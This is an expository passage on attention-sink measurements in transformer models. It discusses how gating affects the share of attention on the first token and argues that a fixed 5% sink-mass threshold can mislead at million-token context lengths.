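No one has yet published a measurement of sink mass, the average share of attention on the first token, at a million tokens. Despite their paper's title, Rizwan and colleagues trained models of about one million parameters and tested them on at most 768 tokens. They only planned a million-token test of Kimi K3, with thresholds fixed in advance. Qiu and colleagues tested gating at 128,000 tokens, where it raised the score on RULER, a long-context benchmark, from 31.7 to 58.8. That score measures performance, however, and their figures for first-token attention come from ordinary language-modelling text.

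In the small models, gating lowered sink mass only from 31.6% to 26.1%. This difference is well within the variation between training runs, since three runs of the ungated model gave 8.9%, 40.5% and 45.5%. The average gate value was 0.686, compared with 0.116 in the large model, so the gates had not learned to close. The hybrids had a sink mass of about 18% to 20% in their two softmax layers, but they failed to learn the retrieval task, so they are poor evidence about working hybrids.

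The same experiment shows why sink mass is hard to compare across lengths. In the ungated model, sink mass fell from 31.6% at 96 tokens to 12.6% at 768, but the first token's attention rose from 30 times an even share to 97 times. Rizwan and colleagues plan to count the sink in Kimi K3 as fixed if sink mass stays below 5% at every length and the model also passes their other sink measures. At a million tokens, a first token with 4% of the attention would meet the 5% limit, but it would have 40,000 times an even share and could still be by far the brightest token in an attention map.
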